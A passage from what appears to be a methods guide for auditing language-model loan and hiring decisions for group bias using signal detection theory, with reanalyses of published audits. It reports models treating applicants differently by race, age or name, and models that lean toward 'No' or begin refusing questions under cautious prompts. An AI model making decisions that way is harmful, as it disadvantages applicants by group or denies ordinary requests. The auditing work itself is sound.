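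*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear correction with the 1/(2N) rule in simulations. The log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d' on average, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. Both did worst with observers who said "yes" to nearly everything. When the true d' was 1 and the false-alarm rate was 95 percent, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d' of only 0.56 in experiments with 100 trials. A very lenient model can therefore look worse at reading applications than it is.

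The log-linear correction has little effect when rates are moderate. In the worked example, it changes the criterion shift from 0.183 to 0.181. But when a model approves almost everyone, the estimate can depend mostly on the correction. Suppose a model approves 196 of 200 unqualified applicants in each group, all 200 qualified applicants in group A, and 199 of 200 in group B. The groups differ by one denial, yet the log-linear correction gives a criterion shift of 0.19, slightly more than in the worked example. The 1/(2N) rule gives 0.12, and adding a quarter of a case to each count instead of a half gives 0.26. Under the log-linear correction, the same denial also produces a sensitivity gap of −0.37.

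Unequal sample sizes can create a criterion shift even when the model treats both groups the same. If a model approves all of 1,000 qualified applicants in group A and all of 100 in group B, the log-linear correction sets the hit rates at 99.95 and 99.50 percent. This difference alone adds 0.36 to the criterion shift, which is another reason to test the same number of applications in each group.

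Bayesian software avoids infinite values by combining the data with a prior, a range of plausible values chosen in advance. The prior is also a correction, though a less visible one. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* analyzes a memory experiment in which one participant never used the lowest rating. When the software estimated each person's thresholds separately, the prior alone determined that participant's lowest threshold.

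The auditor should report the criterion shift as "not estimable" when any of the four rates is 0 or 1, or when two reasonable corrections give noticeably different answers. The auditor should still publish the raw counts, which can support a weaker statement. Zero denials among 200 qualified applicants means, with 95 percent confidence, that the true denial rate is below about 1.5 percent. If the auditor treats the false-alarm rate of 98 percent as exact, group A's criterion is then below about −2.1. The auditor can then say that the model is extremely lenient without saying whether it applies a double standard.

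It is better to adjust the applications after a pilot, as described earlier. Morla and colleagues found no group differences in lending for either Claude Haiku or Llama 3.1 8B, but they give Claude's result less weight because Claude approved nearly all of the borderline loans and 36 percent of those that clearly should have been rejected. This left little room for an applicant's name to change the decision.

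### Unequal variances and the z-ROC

The formulas assume that evidence varies equally among qualified and unqualified applicants. If it does not, d' changes with the criterion even though the curves stay the same. Let the unqualified curve have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the qualified curve an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25. Three thresholds on those two curves give:

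| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d' from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 50.0% | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.75 | 72.6% | 22.7% | 0.60 | −0.75 | 1.35 |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 0.00 | −1.50 | 1.50 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hit rates against false-alarm rates. Plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) instead gives a z-ROC. If the evidence follows one bell curve for the qualified and another for the unqualified, the points lie on a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the unqualified curve divided by that of the qualified curve. A slope of 1 means the variances are equal, but here the slope is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8.

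For two groups with similar criteria, the error is small. On these curves, moving the threshold by 0.2 for group B produces a criterion shift of 0.18 and a false sensitivity gap of only 0.04. The error is more serious when an auditor compares a strict prompt with a lenient one, or two models that differ widely in strictness. A single measure of sensitivity is then safer, such as dₐ, which is the height of the line where z(false-alarm rate) is zero, multiplied by √(2/(1 + slope²)). dₐ is 1.33 for all three rows of the table.

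Approve-or-deny replies give only one point per group, which is not enough to draw a line. Asking for a rating from 1 ("certainly deny") to 6 ("certainly approve") gives five points. The auditor first counts only a 6 as approval, then a 5 or 6, and so on, calculating a hit rate and a false-alarm rate each time. If two groups' points lie on the same line but at different places along it, the groups differ in criterion but not in sensitivity. Ratings also reduce the need for corrections because analysts can merge neighboring categories until no rate is 0 or 1, as Hautus notes.

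Estimating the variances takes a lot of data. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* estimates a standard deviation of 1.24 for the signal curve from 300 ratings by one person, with a 95 percent interval of 0.89 to 1.69. Memory experiments have repeatedly found more variation in the signal curve than in the noise curve, but this participant's data are also consistent with equal variances.

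An auditor can use the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, if the provider makes them available. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) did this for factual questions with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Confidence was the average log-probability of the words in the answer, and correct answers took the place of qualified applicants. The z-ROCs were nearly straight, which supports using bell curves, but their slopes differed by model: 0.78 for Mistral, 0.91 for Llama 3 Instruct, 1.01 for Gemma 2 and 1.18 for the base version of Llama 3. The order of the models by slope was the same on a second set of questions.

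The slopes also depend on how the analyst groups the probabilities. Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), an earlier study of three of those models, reported slopes of 0.57 for Mistral, 0.63 for Llama 3 Instruct and 0.78 for the base model. Its automatic scorer later turned out to miss many correct answers, especially long ones. But the newer study's slopes for the same models were higher (0.81, 0.86 and 1.18) even before Cacioli corrected the labels, so the scorer seems to explain little of the difference. The grouping is the likelier cause, because the earlier study divided the confidence scale into 20 categories of equal width, which left some almost empty, while the newer one used eight categories of roughly equal size. An auditor should try more than one grouping and be cautious if the slope changes.

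None of these slopes comes from approval decisions, so an auditor cannot assume they apply to loans or jobs. Asking for a rating may also change how the model reads a file. When models rate their own certainty from 0 to 100, most answers may fall on a few round numbers. Cacioli cites a study in which three values accounted for more than 78 percent of replies. Ratings and probabilities are best used to check the shape of the curves, while the criterion should be estimated from the decisions the deployed system would make.

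### Separating bias from run-to-run noise

Language models often give different answers to the same input, so if a model approves a file under one name and denies it under another, the name may not be the cause. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Instability Floors* using FairMedAgent, their test software for AI agents that make clinical decisions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 sixteen invented patient cases ten times each, changing nothing between runs, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7 percent of the time on average, a figure they call the instability floor.

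The floor varied widely between decisions. It was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled substances, a decision for which the model had no written criteria. The average floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent across six models, and neither model size nor vendor predicted it. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for the model, task and settings under test.

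A small trial run showed why it matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared a reference description of the patient with five demographic alternatives and with an exact copy of itself. The copy changed 5 of 24 decisions. The largest demographic difference, for a Black woman on Medicaid, changed 6. Without the copy, that could have passed for a finding of bias. (They later discovered that one prompt in the reference version had been reworded, so even the count of 5 is not a clean measure of noise.)

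But a flip rate close to the floor does not prove that a model is fair. If the model approves a file with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the floor. When the two runs use different names, the expected flip rate is the average of the two floors plus the square of the difference in approval probability. For example, suppose the model approves a file 60 percent of the time under a group A name and 50 percent under a group B name. The floors are 48 and 50 percent, which average 49 percent, and the expected flip rate is 50 percent, so the ten-point penalty adds only one point.

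Measuring the floor for only one group can be worse. If the model approves 60 percent of the time for group A and 70 percent for group B, the expected flip rate between groups is 46 percent, below group A's floor of 48 percent. The model would then look more consistent when the group changes than when nothing changes, even though the group has a real effect.

The direction of the flips is far more informative than their number. In the matched example, 46 of 400 files changed, or 11.5 percent. If the name had the same effect on every file of a given merit, the average floor would be about 11.2 percent, and the flip rate would look like noise. But the flips split 34 to 12 by direction, which is strong evidence that the name matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend a signed test such as McNemar's, which is valid with one run per name for each file. Repeated runs are needed only to measure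 the floor or the effect on a particular file.

Repeated runs on the same files, however, do not provide independent evidence. An auditor who ran the worked example ten times and treated the results as 8,000 independent decisions would report a standard error of 0.03 instead of 0.10. If the model gave the same answers every time, the extra 7,200 decisions would add no information. The auditor should average the repeats within each file or include an effect for each file in the regression.

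Auditors can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave the same decisions on repeated runs, but a model hosted by an outside provider still gave different decisions in 2.3 percent of comparisons. Taking the majority vote of five runs removed 39 percent of Claude Haiku's noise floor.

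Both methods change the system under test. At temperature zero, a name that lowers the chance of approval from 51 to 49 percent can change the decision every time, while one that lowers it from 90 to 60 percent never changes it. Cacioli found that temperature can affect sensitivity as well as the criterion. The audit should therefore use the deployed system's settings. It should also run the names in random order, so that an update to a hosted model does not affect one group more than another.

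### Comparing more than two groups

Noise is easier to mistake for bias when there are many groups. Morla and colleagues gave each file six names, one for each combination of two sexes and three racial or ethnic groups, and measured the spread between the file's highest and lowest scores. In an early draft, they compared this spread with the difference in scores between two runs of the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

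The larger spread was almost entirely an artifact of comparing six scores with two. The spread of six scores is the difference between the highest and the lowest, which is the largest difference among 15 pairs, so it will usually exceed the difference between two scores even if all six are noise. For bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average spread is 2.53 for six scores and 1.13 for two, a ratio of 2.25 without any bias. The same problem affects yes-or-no decisions. If a model approves at random 10 percent of the time, six decisions on a file are not unanimous 2.6 times as often as two.

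The remedy is to compare like with like. Morla and colleagues ran every input at least twice, measured how much the scores varied, and calculated the six-way spread that this noise alone would produce. They allowed each file its own amount of noise, because some files gave much steadier scores than others. Of the 40 combinations of model, field and prompt they could check, 32 exceeded the old floor and only 10 exceeded the new one. Most of those 10 came from a model that hardly varied between runs, so its floor was close to zero and the ratio meant little. (They confirmed that the benchmark could detect a large disparity by planting one.)

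The same thing happens with criteria. In the worked example, each group's c has a standard error of 0.07. With six groups of that size and no double standard, the strictest and most lenient criteria would differ by 0.18 on average, the same as the shift between groups A and B. An auditor who picks the largest of several shifts and tests it as if it were the only one will often report a double standard that does not exist.

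A randomization test avoids this. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the six copies of each file, recalculates every group's criterion, and records the difference between the highest and the lowest. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. Shuffling must be able to change the measure being tested. The average spread within files, which Morla and colleagues first used, stays the same under every shuffle, so a test based on it could never detect a difference between groups.

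The randomization test on average scores detected differences in 4 of 34 combinations, all in hiring, after correction for the number of tests. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. None of the four had exceeded the noise floor, because a small but consistent difference barely widens the spread. Among combinations whose floor was not close to zero, two reliably exceeded it, but these showed no consistent order of groups. An audit therefore needs to test the direction of differences as well as measure their size.

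### How many decisions an audit needs

The table shows roughly how many decisions, across both groups, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference at the 5 percent level, based on the standard errors from the worked example. The matched columns assume that the model treats the two copies of a file as consistently as in the example.

| True difference | Criterion shift, separate files | Criterion shift, matched files | Sensitivity gap, separate files | Sensitivity gap, matched files |
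|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,100 | 1,900 | 24,400 | 7,800 |
| 0.2 | 1,500 | 490 | 6,100 | 1,900 |
| 0.3 | 680 | 220 | 2,700 | 860 |

Matching reduces the number of decisions needed by about two-thirds. Detecting a sensitivity gap always takes four times as many decisions as detecting a criterion shift of the same numerical size. An audit designed to detect a shift will therefore usually be too small to rule out a moderate gap, and auditors should report the interval for the gap instead of saying that there was none.

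A pilot can measure consistency instead of assuming it, but it must not be too small. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated how many cases would give an expected 25 changed decisions from noise alone. They got 184 using the noise floor from their first four cases, and 289 using the floor from all sixteen.

The decisions are cheap to collect. Morla and colleagues put the cost of 1,080 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 at about $2.20 in August 2026, so 6,100 similar calls would cost around $12. Writing thousands of distinct applications with reliable merit labels and finding enough names for each group is much harder. An auditor who runs short of applications or names can run the same files more often, but beyond a few runs per file, this mostly makes the estimates more precise for those particular files and names.

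## Checking how stable a model's strictness is

The intervals in the previous section allow for chance in the choice of applications and names. They do not cover the effects of a lender rewriting its prompt, switching to a newer model or asking for the answer in a different form. Experiments on other kinds of decision suggest that a new prompt or answer format can change general strictness a good deal while changing sensitivity much less, so one audit may not hold after such changes. None of these experiments compares groups of people, so the auditor still has to measure whether a criterion shift changes along with general strictness.

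### Two releases of the same model

The zero point of c depends on the mix of test cases, which makes it hard to compare strictness between models. Dong and colleagues got around this with FLIPACT, a test in which a rule fixes the zero point. Each question describes a physical problem, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice. The state of the room is a whole number v, with 0 as normal, and the tool moves it by m steps. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer to normal it leaves the room:

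evidence score = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room is at −2. A humidifier that adds two steps brings it to 0, for a score of +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps takes it to −5, for a score of −3. The right answer is "Yes" if the score is above zero. Language models estimated each tool's effect, and the rule produced all 1,880 answers from those estimates.

The researchers fitted a curve to each model's answers:

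probability of "Yes" = 1/(1 + e^(−a × (score − τ)))

As in the earlier regression with graded merit, the slope a measures sensitivity and the crossing point τ is the criterion. A positive τ means the model is conservative, saying "Yes" less often than the rule warrants. Of the 44 open models in the study, 21 answered without step-by-step reasoning and had a well-determined criterion, and 18 of those 21 were conservative.

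The January 2025 and June 2025 releases of Mistral Small both have 24 billion parameters, but the first had a τ of +2.18 and the second a τ of −1.10. Their published accuracy figures imply that the first said "Yes" to about 44 percent of the questions where the tool would help and 22 percent of those where it would not. The second said "Yes" to about 76 and 48 percent. By the usual formulas, d' is about 0.6 for the first and 0.8 for the second, but c falls from about 0.46 to −0.33. A lender making the same upgrade could get a far more lenient system and hardly notice a difference in accuracy.

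The exact values of τ are less reliable than their signs. Most models said "Yes" less often when the tool would make things worse, but they accepted tools that would leave things no better about as often as helpful ones. The size of the benefit or harm made little difference. The median "Yes" rate was 13 percent at a score of −1, 40 percent at 0, 43 percent at +1 and 46 percent at +3. In 9 of the 21 models, the observed rate never reached one half, so τ comes from the fitted curve rather than an observed crossing. An auditor who uses graded merit should plot the raw approval rates before reporting a crossing point.

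Strictness on these questions also predicted little about strictness elsewhere. Across 18 models, the correlation between τ and c was close to zero on two other benchmarks that test when to act, and weak on a third (0.19). It was 0.51 on a fourth, but that result depended on three models. Sensitivity was more consistent across benchmarks, with correlations of about 0.7 on three of the four. A vendor's figure for its model's caution on a general benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how strict the model will be with loan files.

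Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion on purpose. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that tracked its own "Yes" and "No" answers, then steered the model by pushing its activations along that direction as it ran. With steering, the January release of Mistral Small called a tool in 55 percent of cases on a separate benchmark, up from 37 percent, and its c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. They then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. The criterion moved toward acting in all four, though in one the change fell just short of significance, and sensitivity did not change significantly in any. In Qwen3-8B, τ went from +2.33 to −2.11 and the slope from 0.47 to 0.55.

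In both experiments, the researchers chose steering strengths that kept sensitivity near its starting value, and for two of the four trained models they could not rule out a meaningful change in sensitivity. So the criterion can move with almost no change in sensitivity, but it will not always do so. When they trained the same models on the correct answers instead, both sensitivity and the criterion moved.

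### A high bar or a preference for "No"

A model that often answers "No" may require strong evidence before acting, or it may just be biased toward the word. Dong and colleagues tested this by reversing the questions so that "No" meant going ahead, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model that requires strong evidence should now answer "Yes" most of the time, while a model biased toward "No" will keep giving that answer and so appear to need little evidence to act.

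They treated the criterion under each wording as a bar plus or minus a word preference:

criterion under the usual question = bar + preference for "No"

criterion under the reversed question = bar − preference for "No"

The bar is the average of the two criteria, and the preference is half the difference between them. In four of the 16 models tested this way (three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B), the preference was between 3 and 4 points on the evidence scale and the bar was within a point of zero, so their apparent caution came almost entirely from a habit of saying "No". The other twelve still had a conservative bar, although five of them gave mixed or unusable results under the reversed wordings.

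Ordinary rewording mattered less. When the researchers replaced "a wise choice" with phrases such as "appropriate" or "the right tool", at least 15 of the 16 models stayed conservative under every version, and the order of the models changed only moderately. This is some evidence that the models themselves have a conservative disposition.

An auditor can adapt the method by asking "Should the lender approve this application?" and, in a separate conversation, "Should the lender deny this application?" Both questions take "Yes" or "No", and a "No" to the second counts as an approval. Suppose two models, both with a d' of 1.5, give these results:

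| Model | Question | Qualified approved | Unqualified approved | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High bar | Approve? | 60% | 11% | 0.5 |
| High bar | Deny? | 60% | 11% | 0.5 |
| Prefers "No" | Approve? | 60% | 11% | 0.5 |
| Prefers "No" | Deny? | 89% | 40% | −0.5 |

The first model has a bar of 0.5 and no word preference, while the second has a bar of 0 and a preference of 0.5. If the lender's system only uses the first question, applicants fare equally badly under both models, and auditors should still report a c of 0.5. But the second model might become much more lenient if someone rephrased the question.

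If a preference for "No" is equally strong for both groups, it adds the same amount to each group's criterion and cancels out of the criterion shift. The auditor should therefore calculate the shift under both questions. If the two shifts agree, the choice of answer word is probably not causing the double standard. If they differ, the word preference may depend on the group, or the model may treat a question about denial as a different task. The second question may also draw more refusals, so the auditor should record refusals separately for each wording.

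If a system requires "APPROVE" or "DENY" instead of "Yes" or "No", the auditor can use letters for the two answers and swap which letter means approval. However, using letters can also change how models rank by sensitivity. When Dong and colleagues used lettered options with "No" first, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.58 with the original. The correlation was at least 0.87 for their other rewordings that kept "Yes" as the answer for acting.

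### System prompts

An operator usually gives a model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions for every case. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering helpfully, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each priority had three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level. The requests stayed the same across prompts, and the models were supposed to refuse the unsafe ones.

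The study scores refusal as the positive response, so its results must be converted to describe approvals. If answering a request counts as approving it, and a safe request counts as a qualified applicant, the approval hit rate is one minus the study's false-alarm rate, and the approval false-alarm rate is one minus its hit rate. Since z(1 − p) equals −z(p), d' stays the same and c changes sign.

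After translation, the average c was −0.55 under prompts that put answering first and −0.30 under prompts that put refusing first. The models were lenient under both but on average 0.25 stricter under the second, and all 13 shifted in that direction. If a loan model with a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0 became 0.25 stricter, its approval rate would fall from 50 to 42.5 percent, assuming half of its applicants are qualified.

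More detailed prompts also made the models stricter. The average c rose from −0.51 with vague instructions to −0.44 with explicit ones and −0.36 with explicit ones that said what to do in uncertain cases. Average d' barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A lender that only meant to clarify its policy might also make its model stricter.

The researchers measured these effects with partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors' contributions are set aside:

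| Factor | Effect on the criterion | Effect on d' |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in the prompt | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Level of detail | 0.188 | 0.014 (not significant) |
| Model | 0.942 | 0.914 |

The prompt affected the criterion much more than sensitivity, but the choice of model mattered more than either feature of the prompt. Strictness seems to depend largely on the model and less on the prompt, which the operator can edit.

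There is less evidence for the strongest models. Ten open models each answered 850 requests under every prompt, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30. When the researchers limited all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the prompt's priority still affected the criterion (0.215) more than d' (0.060). But only eight of those requests were unsafe, so one changed answer under a given prompt moves a model's refusal rate for unsafe requests by 12.5 percentage points. The analysis also counted clarifying questions and partial help as answers, which could affect the results as much here as it does for loan decisions.

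A cautious prompt does not always make a model stricter. In an exploratory test on factual questions, Cacioli gave models a conservative system prompt. The criterion moved by at most 0.11, while sensitivity (d') fell by 0.11 to 0.25. Two of the models also began refusing 8 to 11 percent of the questions. An auditor who finds more denials after a prompt change should check d' before concluding that the model has become stricter.

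### Telling the model what to expect

A prompt might also mention that most of a lender's applicants are creditworthy. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested how such a sentence affects a different judgment, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The sentence gave the share of AI texts as 20, 50 or 80 percent. He used six open base models and their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants.

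Raising the stated share from 20 to 80 percent moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and d' by 0.14. In 24 of 72 comparisons, the criterion did not move at all, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated share. In the other 48, it always moved toward "AI", by about 1.8 on average. d' changed in no consistent direction, though the change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. Many of the models could hardly do the task, with d' near or even below zero, so d' often had little room to fall.

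Some movement is reasonable. A decision-maker who expects more qualified applicants should accept weaker evidence from each one. If wrong approvals and wrong denials are equally costly and a share q of applicants is qualified, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is:

best c = ln((1 − q)/q) ÷ d'

With a d' of 1.5, the best c is 0.92 when 20 percent are qualified and −0.92 when 80 percent are, a difference of 1.85. The models did not follow this ideal closely. Their log-odds for answering "AI" should have risen by 2.77, but they rose by 6 to 51 percent of that amount in the base models and by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount in five of the six post-trained models. The rise also depended on the wording. In the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B, it was 10.65 when the sentence gave the share of AI texts first and 5.61 when it gave the share of human texts first.

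Details that carry no information also had large effects. Just including the sentence moved the criterion by 0.42 on average, and swapping the order of the two answer options moved it by 0.78. The base version of OLMo 2 called 89 percent of short chat messages AI-written with the options in one order and none with the order reversed. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together.

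For a lender, the risk is greatest when a base rate refers to only some applicants. If a file quoted the default rate for the applicant's neighborhood, the model might apply a stricter standard only to applicants from that neighborhood, and it might also overreact to the number. Laubrock did not test this, but an auditor could by running the same files with and without the figure.

### Temperature

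Cacioli tested whether temperature works as a simple control for strictness by having three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. As in his later study, he used the log-probability of each answer as the evidence.

Temperature changed both strictness and discrimination. In Llama 3 Instruct, c rose from −2.85 to −2.07 on the larger set of questions as the temperature increased, so the model became less liberal. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random correct answer has stronger evidence than a random incorrect one, rose from 0.74 to 0.81, and it also rose in the other two models. This increase did not reflect greater knowledge. The base version of Llama 3 answered 59 percent of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and 34 percent at 2.0. Higher temperatures spread the log-probabilities of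 right and wrong answers further apart, and also changed the answers being judged. In an experiment with people, by contrast, a payment for saying "Yes" does not change the stimulus.

These results concern confidence in facts, and a one-word decision on a loan should behave differently. Suppose a model's log-odds for approving a file are L at a temperature of 1. At temperature T, it approves with this probability:

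probability of approval = 1/(1 + e^(−L/T))

At a temperature near zero, the model approves every file with a positive L. Raising the temperature is like adding random noise to L, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 × T. If L has a standard deviation of 2 among files of the same merit, raising T from near 0 to 1 makes the total spread about 1.35 times as large. Any measure expressed in units of that spread shrinks by the same factor, so a d' of 1.5 becomes 1.1, a c of 0.5 becomes 0.37, and a criterion shift of 0.2 becomes 0.15.

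The double standard looks a quarter smaller, although the model's log-odds for every file are unchanged. Dividing the shift by d' gives 0.13 at both temperatures, so the ratio is a better basis for comparison. This works only if the model answers without writing out its reasoning first. Otherwise, the temperature changes the reasoning too, and the effect of temperature on the decision is much harder to predict.

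### What to vary, and how to read the result

After running the main audit on the system as deployed, the auditor can change one setting at a time, starting with those the operator is most likely to change. A few rewordings of the system prompt, both orders of the answer options and the approve-or-deny reversal are easy to run. It is also worth testing the system with and without any sentence about the applicant pool.

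Step-by-step reasoning and the option to ask for more information also belong on the list of settings. When Dong and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning, τ fell from 2.67 to 1.57 in Qwen3.5-27B and by similar amounts in three other models, but rose slightly in Qwen3-32B. They also tested JEV, a model that returns a probability instead of text, on requests where it should sometimes call a tool and sometimes ask a question first. Its c was −1.15 with only two options and +0.02 with a third option to ask. A lender that adds a "request documents" button may find that its model becomes stricter about approvals.

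For each change, the auditor needs to know whether the bar moved for everyone or more for one group. Take the worked example from the previous section, with 200 qualified and 200 unqualified applicants in each group, and suppose the auditor tries two cautious prompts:

| Prompt | Group A approved (qualified, unqualified) | Group B approved (qualified, unqualified) | General strictness | Criterion shift | Approval gap (points) |
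|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160, 50 | 148, 40 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| Cautious 1 | 134, 28 | 119, 21 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 5.5 |
| Cautious 2 | 148, 38 | 103, 15 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 17.0 |

Both cautious prompts raise general strictness by 0.4. The first raises both groups' criteria about equally and leaves the double standard unchanged. The second raises group A's criterion by 0.2 and group B's by 0.6, so the double standard triples. An auditor who tracked only general strictness would see no difference between the two prompts.

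The auditor can also make this comparison in the probit regression by coding the original prompt as −½ and the new one as +½, then adding prompt as a predictor, along with its two-way interactions with merit and group and the three-way interaction. The prompt coefficient with its sign reversed is the change in general strictness, and the prompt × group coefficient with its sign reversed is the change in the criterion shift. The prompt × merit coefficient is the change in average sensitivity and keeps its sign.

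A changed criterion shift is easy to interpret only when d' is the same for both groups. In the earlier example of erratic scoring, where group B's scores had twice the spread, a single bar of 1.5 for everyone gave a criterion shift of −0.75. If a more lenient prompt lowered that bar to −1.5, the shift would become +0.75, which would look like a new bias against group B even though both groups still faced the same bar. Neumark's correction gives a penalty of zero in both cases. When d' differs between groups, the auditor should therefore compare the corrected penalties as well as the shifts, keeping in mind the assumption behind the correction.

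Detecting a change in the shift between prompts takes more data than detecting a shift of the same size under one prompt, because the estimate from each prompt contains error. If those errors are unrelated, each prompt needs twice as many decisions. Detecting a change of 0.2 would take about 980 matched decisions per prompt, or nearly 2,000 in total, compared with 490 for a shift of 0.2 under one prompt. With far fewer decisions, the interval for the change will usually be too wide to show that the double standard is stable.

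## Reading published audits that report only approval rates

Most published audits of language models give an approval rate for each group, or only the gap between two rates. None of the audits discussed here reports hit and false-alarm rates by group, but a reader can still use four checks to learn something from them.

1. Find the approval rates. The difference between the two groups' z-transformed rates is Scanlan's measure, which is less distorted by strictness than the approval gap. If the audit gives only a gap and an overall rate, divide the gap by the height of the standard bell curve at z(overall rate). A three-point gap is a difference of about 0.08 when approval is 50 percent, but about 0.29 when it is 95 percent.
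2. Check whether merit varied, and whether anyone fixed in advance which applicants were qualified.
3. See how the researchers counted non-answers, and whether the answer format allowed any.
4. Work out which of the three quantities the published figures can support.

| Published figures | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|
| Approval rates by group | A rough criterion shift, if d' is the same for both groups |
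| Approval rates by group at several levels of merit, but no standard for who is qualified | Criterion shift and sensitivity gap across those levels, but not general strictness |
| Approvals of unqualified applicants only | The sum c + d'/2 for each group, but neither part separately |
| Approval rates by group for qualified and unqualified applicants | All three quantities |

Audits with matched applications often publish another useful figure, the number of decisions that changed in each direction. Suppose a group A name multiplies the odds of approval by k on every file. If a file's odds are o under the group B name, the chance of approval only under the group A name, divided by the chance of approval only under the group B name, is:

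[ko/(1 + ko) × 1/(1 + o)] ÷ [1/(1 + ko) × o/(1 + o)] = k

The file's own odds cancel out, so the ratio does not depend on how strict the model is. In the earlier matched example, 34 changes favored group A and 12 favored group B, a ratio of 2.8. The ratio allows a rough comparison between models that approve very different numbers of people, but only if the name has the same effect on every file and the remaining variation is random.

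### Log-odds in an early audit of Claude 2.0

Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023) was one of the first audits of a language model across many kinds of decision. The researchers used a model to write questions for 70 decision scenarios, such as whether to grant a loan or offer housing. They varied the person's age, gender and race, either by stating them or by using a name that suggested race and gender. In every question, "yes" was the answer that favored the person.

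Instead of counting approvals, they used the probabilities that Claude 2.0 assigned to the two answers:

log-odds = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

The discrimination score is the average log-odds for a group minus the log-odds for a baseline person, a 60-year-old white man. A regression adjusts for differences between scenarios. A negative score means the group is worse off than the baseline.

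Log-odds reduce the problem of ceilings and floors. A score of −0.5 lowers a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 38 percent, but lowers a 95 percent chance only to 92 percent. The penalty is the same in both cases, although it would look much smaller in the second if we compared probabilities. If the software always chose the more likely answer, the second penalty would not change the decision.

Without any special instructions, Claude 2.0 favored women and non-white people over the baseline and disadvantaged people over 60. The race and gender effects were larger when the prompt stated the person's group than when only a name suggested it. Claude 2.0 is several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

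The researchers also tried telling the model in the prompt that discrimination is illegal or that demographic details should not affect the decision, or asking it to reason aloud about avoiding bias. Several of these instructions brought the scores close to zero, and the new decisions remained highly correlated with the old ones. But a correlation doesn't measure changes in general strictness. If an instruction lowered the log-odds of every answer by the same amount, fewer people would be approved, yet the correlation would still be perfect.

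The questions had no correct answers, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Their score therefore comes closest to measuring a criterion shift. It cannot show whether Claude 2.0 was too strict overall or judged some groups less accurately.

### A mortgage experiment with larger gaps for weaker applicants

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining three credit scores (640, 715 and 790) with two racial labels (Black and white). GPT-4 Turbo judged all 6,000 versions. It approved about 95.5 percent of those labeled white and 87.0 percent of the otherwise identical ones labeled Black.

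The gap was largest for weaker applicants. In the researchers' linear regression, it averaged 8.5 percentage points but was 13.3 percentage points for applicants with a credit score one standard deviation (61 points) below the mean. It also grew with the applicant's debt relative to income and with the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The researchers suggest that the harms may compound, with weaker Black applicants penalized twice.

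A ceiling on approval rates could produce much of this pattern. GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly all white applicants with high scores, and most Black applicants with high scores were also well above the approval threshold, so the same penalty would change fewer decisions at a score of 790 than at 640. To test this, the table compares the gaps from the linear regression with those that a constant penalty would produce. One version of the penalty lowers the log-odds of approval by 1.19 for every Black applicant, as in the simplest of the researchers' logistic regressions. The other is a criterion shift of 0.60 on bell curves, chosen to match the average approval rates.

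| Credit score | Gap in the linear regression (points) | Gap from a constant log-odds penalty | Gap from a constant criterion shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 14.4 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| 715 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| 790 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The constant penalties account for about 70 to 80 percent of the narrowing between 640 and 790. A criterion shift and a high approval rate can therefore explain most of the pattern without an extra penalty on Black applicants with weak applications.

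A sensitivity gap might explain the rest, but GPT-4 Turbo separated stronger credit scores from weaker ones better when the applicant was labeled Black. If it had been less sensitive to differences between Black applicants' files, their approval would have depended less on credit score. Another of the logistic regressions, which lets the effect of credit score differ by race, implies that white applicants were approved 97.7 percent of the time with a score of 790 and 93.0 percent with a score of 640. For Black applicants, the rates were 94.4 and 78.0 percent. The d' between the two scores is therefore 0.52 for white applicants and 0.82 for Black applicants.

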